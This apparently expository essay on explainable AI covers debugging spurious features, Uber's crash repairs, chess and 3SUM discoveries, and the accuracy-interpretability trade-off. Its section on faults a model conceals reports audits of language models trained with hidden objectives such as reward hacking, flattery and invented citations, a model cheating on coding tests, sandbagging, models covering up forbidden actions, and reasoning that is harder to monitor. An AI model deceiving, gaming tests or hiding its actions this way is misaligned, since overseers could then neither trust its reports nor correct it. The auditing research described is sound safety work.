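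If the engineer does find the tag, the simplest remedy is to change the training images, for instance by adding the tag to images of other classes until it no longer predicts anything. In 2021, Gregory Plumb, Marco Tulio Ribeiro and Ameet Talwalkar proposed a procedure that identifies the patterns a model has learned, picks out the spurious ones and alters the data to break them.

Another approach uses the explanation itself during training. Andrew Ross, Michael Hughes and Finale Doshi-Velez proposed in 2017 to train models by constraining their explanations, and Laura Rieger and colleagues followed in 2020 with a method that penalises explanations which conflict with prior knowledge. In its simplest form, the network learns by minimising

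*L* = prediction error + *λ* Σ *R*ᵢ²

where *R*ᵢ is the sensitivity of the output to pixel *i*, the sum covers the pixels under the tag, and *λ* sets how heavily the penalty counts. The network can no longer reduce *L* by reading the tag unless the gain in accuracy outweighs the penalty. Someone still has to mark the tag in the images, and the explanation has to be faithful. If *R* fails to register a blurred background, penalising it will leave the network as dependent on the blur as before.

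Whether such a repair raises accuracy depends on where the engineer measures it. A network that detects arthritis from the tag alone might be right for 95 per cent of patients at the hospital that supplied the training images and for 50 per cent elsewhere. After the repair, it might use the knee itself and be right for 85 per cent of patients everywhere. Accuracy would then fall by 10 percentage points at the first hospital and rise by 35 elsewhere. A developer who tests only on images from the first hospital would see a loss and might undo the repair. Such repairs can also do real damage, as Fereshte Khani and Percy Liang warned in 2020, because removing a spurious feature can reduce accuracy and affect some groups more than others.

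Uber tested its repairs more directly. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company changed the software so that it kept an object's earlier positions when the classification changed, braked without delay in an emergency, and braked hard even when it could not avoid a collision. Uber also left Volvo's own emergency braking on, which it had previously disabled whenever the car drove itself. It then ran the sensor data from the crash through the new software, which would have recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and started to brake with more than 4 seconds left, whereas the old version had registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact.

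That is a big improvement, but Uber ran the simulation itself and had changed too much at once for anyone to tell from it which repair mattered most. Removing the delay could also have brought back the false alarms it was meant to prevent. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing its cars at no more than 25 mph.

### Faults that a model conceals

The survey describes control as debugging by developers, and bugs are not deliberately hidden. Researchers in AI safety also worry about capable systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend and conceal that they are doing so. Keeping such systems under human direction requires attentive people who can stop them, as the Tempe crash showed with a much simpler system. It also requires ways to find faults that the system conceals.

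Samuel Marks and colleagues tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a language model a hidden objective of reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how training scores its answers instead of doing the task well, and trained it not to reveal that objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective.

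A single model provides little evidence, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 for *AuditBench*. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. For most of the models, asking about the behaviour rarely produced an admission. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each run ended with ten guesses and counted as a success if any was right.

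The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0 per cent with the best tool. That tool used a second model to write many varied openings of texts for the suspect model to continue, and the continuations often revealed what the suspect model had learned in training. This black-box method needs only the suspect model's outputs, much as Norvig recommended.

Tools that examine the model's internal activity are closer to explanation in the survey's sense, but they did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to audit, and made the agent slightly worse on models trained harder not to confess. One such tool correctly detected signs of competitive programming in a model that cheated on coding problems by writing in the expected test answers. Like the participants in the dog-breed study, the agent did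 not know what to make of the clue. It asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

Sheshadri and colleagues think that this gap may narrow as agents become more capable, and Haiku 4.5 is well behind the best models of late 2026. But they planted each behaviour with narrow training, which may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops on its own. Black-box methods can also fail. In an earlier study that the paper cites, they were not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

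Written reasoning may also become less useful as models improve. Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. People who read only what these models write could therefore miss more of what leads to the models' actions.

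This is partly why Anthropic's team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding how models work to safety research that can produce useful results within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Anthropic's models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and the team now helps investigate why. Lindsey reports progress in translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already runs monitors that build on this work, but the team does not yet consider such tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

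## Explaining to discover, and the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability

Explaining to discover means looking for things a model has got right that people have not yet noticed, whereas explaining to justify, control or improve is mostly about its mistakes. AlphaGo Zero, the survey's example, learned Go by playing against itself, and a newspaper credited it with deriving thousands of years of human knowledge in three days. A commentator at Utrecht University objected in Responsible Intelligent Systems' *AlphaGo knows how to play Go extremely well now, or does it?* (2017) that this knowledge was entirely implicit. The program could not communicate it, and people could extract it only by playing against the program. Adadi and Berrada argue in *Peeking Inside the Black-Box* that only explainable systems are useful for learning new facts.

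### Learning about a model and learning about the world

Suppose chemists train a network to predict which molecules kill a certain bacterium, and a post hoc explanation indicates that the network relies on a particular ring of atoms. If the explanation is faithful, the chemists have learned something about the network, but they do not yet know whether the ring affects the bacterium.

Suppose the training data covered 100 molecules with the ring, of which 64 killed the bacterium, and 100 without it, of which 16 did. The ring was therefore a sound basis for the network's predictions. But 90 of the molecules with the ring dissolved easily in water, compared with 10 of those without it, and nobody recorded this. Among molecules that dissolve easily, 70 per cent kill the bacterium, and among the rest 10 per cent do, with or without the ring. Those rates account for both totals (63 + 1 = 64 and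 7 + 9 = 16). Adding the ring to a new molecule would not make it more likely to kill the bacterium unless the ring also helped it dissolve.

The chemists could find this out by making pairs of molecules that dissolve equally well and differ only in the ring. Until they do, the pattern is a hypothesis, like the link between asthma and survival in the pneumonia records. It may still be valuable, because it suggests which of thousands of possible experiments to try first. According to the University of Bonn's *AI in the natural sciences* (2025), researchers in chemistry, biology and medicine increasingly use AI to develop hypotheses, although it is often unclear how the algorithms reach their results. The university warns of misunderstandings when a model's explanation has no scientific basis.

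### What grandmasters learned from a chess program

Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to do for chess roughly what Adadi and Berrada had wished for in Go. They looked in AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, for concepts that it used and human players did not.

They began with pairs of continuations, one that AlphaZero preferred and one that it had considered and rejected. Each position produces a pattern of activity inside the network, which one can write as a list of numbers *z*. The researchers searched for a second list, *v*, with as many zeros as possible, such that

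*v* · *z*⁺ > *v* · *z*⁻

where *z*⁺ comes from the preferred continuation and *z*⁻ from the rejected one. Such a *v* represents something that AlphaZero's choices had in common, though it has no name.

Most of these candidates would be useless to a person, so the researchers filtered them. They trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated each concept and kept the concept only if the training helped that version choose the right moves in new positions. They also kept only concepts that they could reconstruct better from AlphaZero's games than from human games, which suggested that the concepts were new to people.

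Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions.

This is good evidence that people can learn something from the inside of a superhuman system, but the experiment had only four participants. Some of their improvement may have come from getting used to strange positions. The experiment also counted whatever AlphaZero would have played as the right answer. There was no control group of grandmasters who studied positions chosen without looking inside the network, so the experiment cannot show that looking inside was necessary.

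The grandmasters learned from examples and had to work out what the examples had in common. A newer method, BinProp, puts concepts into words. According to *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026), BinProp searches for concepts that appear more often in winning positions than in losing ones, and it works for chess, Go, draughts and shogi. Players can read these concepts, but they face the same problem as the chemists. Players who are ahead like to exchange pieces, so exchanges may be common in winning positions even if they don't help in equal positions.

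### A proof from a model that nobody can read

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. The method students learn takes about *n*² steps, and decades of research had made it only slightly faster. Computer scientists came to assume that no method could reduce the exponent, and used this assumption to argue that many other problems were hard too.

In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted the assumption with a method that takes about *n*^1.9992 steps. They also reduced the exponent from 3 to 2.9995 for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. For a list of a billion numbers, the new exponent alone removes less than 2 per cent of the steps, but the result matters because it shows that the exponent can be lowered.

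An Anthropic employee asked an internal version of Claude to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions that depend on a related problem being hard. Claude instead developed the algorithm, which makes that problem easier, writing 16 million tokens (short pieces of text) without any human input.

Known results turn 3SUM into the problem of computing a few entries of the product of two long, thin tables of numbers. In 1982 Don Coppersmith published a fast way to compute all the entries. The new algorithm follows his method but skips operations that serve only unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had already tried something similar with other formulas and failed. This approach works with an identity by Arnold Schönhage, which Coppersmith had used, because that identity has unusually convenient gaps.

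The two authors then simplified and strengthened the algorithm, replaced one of its steps with known results, and added a version that answers questions about single entries as they arrive. Claude later checked the main results in Lean, a program that verifies proofs. Another paper that October, *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026), went further in the same direction.

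Experts learned a new technique from this algorithm, although nobody can trace how Claude's weights led to it. If "explainable" describes a system whose workings people can understand, Adadi and Berrada were wrong to say that only explainable systems can teach new facts. Claude did write out reasons why the algorithm works, but readers can check those without knowing anything about Claude. If giving such reasons is enough to make Claude explainable, the survey's claim means little more than that people learn from results they can understand.

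AlphaGo Zero is a harder case because it outputs moves without explaining them. Go players can still learn by watching such programs play. The 37th move in one of AlphaGo's games against Lee Sedol was hard to understand at first and became famous.

The proof also does not show how Claude came to try Schönhage's identity. Readers can understand the theorem without knowing this, but those who want to get better at finding such theorems might well benefit from an explanation of the model itself, as a Go player might from an explanation of AlphaGo Zero.

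### Explain or predict

AlphaGo Zero and Claude are both large neural networks. If networks must be opaque to perform as well as these do, the systems people could learn the most from will also be the hardest to interpret.

*Peeking Inside the Black-Box* treats the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability as one of its four main themes, under the heading "XAI Antithesis: Explain or Predict", and describes it as a general obstacle to using interpretable models. Models that people can understand as a whole have a special structure, which limits how well they predict. The survey therefore recommends an interpretable model when one with a reasonably small number of parts is accurate enough, and a post hoc explanation when the task is too complex for that.

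The contrast predates the survey: in 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman described two cultures in his field. One proposes a model of how nature produced the data and tries to learn about that process. The other, as *The AI/ML Wars* (2022) quotes him, treats nature as a black box and looks for an algorithm that will predict new cases well. An algorithm chosen only for its predictions can easily become a black box too.

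A trade-off between accuracy and interpretability exists only where no available model is best on both counts. The scores in this table are invented.

| Model | Interpretability, out of 10 | Accuracy on loan records | Accuracy on X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short list of rules | 9 | 86% | 61% |
| Additive model | 7 | 85% | 66% |
| Neural network | 2 | 85% | 93% |

The bank faces no trade-off, because the list of rules is both the easiest to understand and the most accurate. The hospital does face one, because the network is far more accurate on X-rays but the hardest to understand. That trade-off would disappear if somebody built a model that scored 9 for interpretability and 93 per cent for accuracy. One good model is therefore enough to prove that a task involves no trade-off, but however many attempts fail, a better model might still exist.

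### Is the trade-off a myth?

Cynthia Rudin thinks people have given up on interpretable models too early. A well-known diagram from DARPA, the US military research agency, shows accuracy falling as models become easier to explain. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) points out that the diagram has no units on its axes and isn't based on data. She also suggests that it would be unfair to compare a decision-tree method from 1984 with a neural network from 2018.

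Her claim is strongest for structured data, which means tables with meaningful columns, such as income or age. When such data is well prepared, she often finds no significant difference in performance between complex and simple models. When she helped to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. Because the team could interpret the results, it could correct the data and its own false assumptions, which improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did. In criminal justice, three rules about age and past crimes did as well as COMPAS, much as Dressel and Farid had found using only two facts.

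Complexity can also reduce accuracy in practice. If clerks enter each of COMPAS's 137 inputs wrongly 1 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁷, or about 75 per cent.

Breiman himself supplied part of a theoretical explanation for Rudin's view. He noticed that many datasets allow many different models that are almost equally accurate, and he called this the Rashomon effect. For example, whether a borrower repays a loan depends partly on illness and other bad luck, so perhaps no model could predict repayment correctly more than 85 per cent of the time. If thousands of models reach 84 per cent, at least one of them is probably simple. This argument is less persuasive for recognising objects in photographs, where the right answer depends much less on luck and a complicated model can improve accuracy more.

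Rudin also rejects post hoc explanation as a way to avoid the trade-off. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90 per cent of cases is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and nobody knows in advance which ones.

Barnaby Crook and colleagues replied in 2023 that both sides had overstated their case. Whether a team faces a trade-off depends on how complex its field is and what limits it works under. An accurate interpretable model may exist in principle even if a team with two months and no specialist can't develop it. This seems right, and it fits the definition, since a model that a team can't develop isn't available to it.

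In 2022, Andrew Bell and colleagues questioned the other half of the trade-off. They measured how well people understood different models in two public-policy settings, using tasks such as predicting a model's output or naming its most important input. People understood the black-box models about as well as the supposedly interpretable ones, so the researchers found no direct trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. One likely reason is that extra information confused people, as it did in the experiments with apartment prices. Testing whether users understand a model is evidently better than judging by its type.

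### Recent measurements on tables of data

The results in *XNNTab* (2025) allow a direct comparison of accuracy on seven datasets, abbreviated here. The scores are macro F1, which averages a model's performance over the classes it has to tell apart, so rare classes count as much as common ones. A perfect score is 1.

| Dataset | Best of three black boxes | Best of three interpretable models | Better of the two traditional interpretable models |
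|---|---|---|---|
| AD | 0.815 | 0.795 | 0.787 |
| CH | 0.751 | 0.752 | 0.735 |
| CR | 0.716 | 0.701 | 0.701 |
| SB | 0.957 | 0.948 | 0.921 |
| CO | 0.942 | 0.878 | 0.844 |
| GE | 0.638 | 0.634 | 0.448 |
| CA | 0.974 | 0.955 | 0.932 |

A black box came first on six datasets, but on five of them its lead was 0.02 or less, small enough that some of it may be chance. Rudin's claim holds up fairly well here, with CO as a clear exception.

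XNNTab was the best interpretable model on every dataset except CR. It is a neural network whose internal activity is translated by a second network into features that people can describe. If only the traditional models, logistic regression and decision trees, count as interpretable, the black box's lead on GE is much larger, at 0.19.

Additive models like the one for pneumonia add up the separate contribution of each input, which fails when inputs interact. Suppose that 10 in 100 patients die without treatment, 5 in 100 with either of two drugs alone and 40 in 100 with both, because the drugs react. Adding the drugs' separate effects predicts that nobody who takes both will die. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) concludes that additive models lose accuracy where complex interactions dominate but remain competitive on tables of data, particularly small ones.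 *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025), however, notes that additive models built from neural networks often lag behind the leading black boxes.

Developers can include the drug reaction by adding terms for pairs of inputs:

score = Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

People usually call such models interpretable because they can plot each pair as a map. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, objects that the maps are often too irregular to compare with what experts know. He restricted each map to a single smooth hill, which may be steeper on one side. On six datasets, the restricted model was about as accurate as a standard additive model and nearly as accurate as models with unrestricted pairs. Accuracy still depended on how many hills a person had to inspect, so a smaller trade-off remained.

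Interpretable models can also require more resources to develop, as Crook and colleagues would expect. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce the sparsest models took significantly longer to train, which they call an "interpretability tax".

### The price of a readable language model

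Language models are a harder test because nobody has a short list of rules that can write a computer program. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the network itself easier to understand. They trained small language models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 remained.

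For each of 20 simple tasks, they then removed as much of each model's network as they could without spoiling its performance. The remaining part, the circuit for that task, was about 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in an ordinary one that predicted text equally well.

One task was to close quoted text with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. A circuit with 9 connections did this almost perfectly. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and a later part of the network copies that type from the opening mark.

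Another circuit tracks whether one list is inside another by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers had used a readable model to form a hypothesis about unreadable ones, and then tested it.

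For a network of a given size, fewer nonzero weights made the model easier to understand but less capable. Making the network larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both interpretability and capability. Larger networks therefore eased the trade-off, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

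In July 2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* reported that people can explain many of the remaining weights individually, unlike the weights of ordinary models. This makes small sparse models even easier to study but does not reduce their cost. Gao and colleagues also concede that more capable models may do complex things in ways that no simple description can capture. For the largest models, they suggest the narrower aim of training a sparse model alongside the ordinary one to reproduce how it handles a single important kind of behaviour, such as deception.
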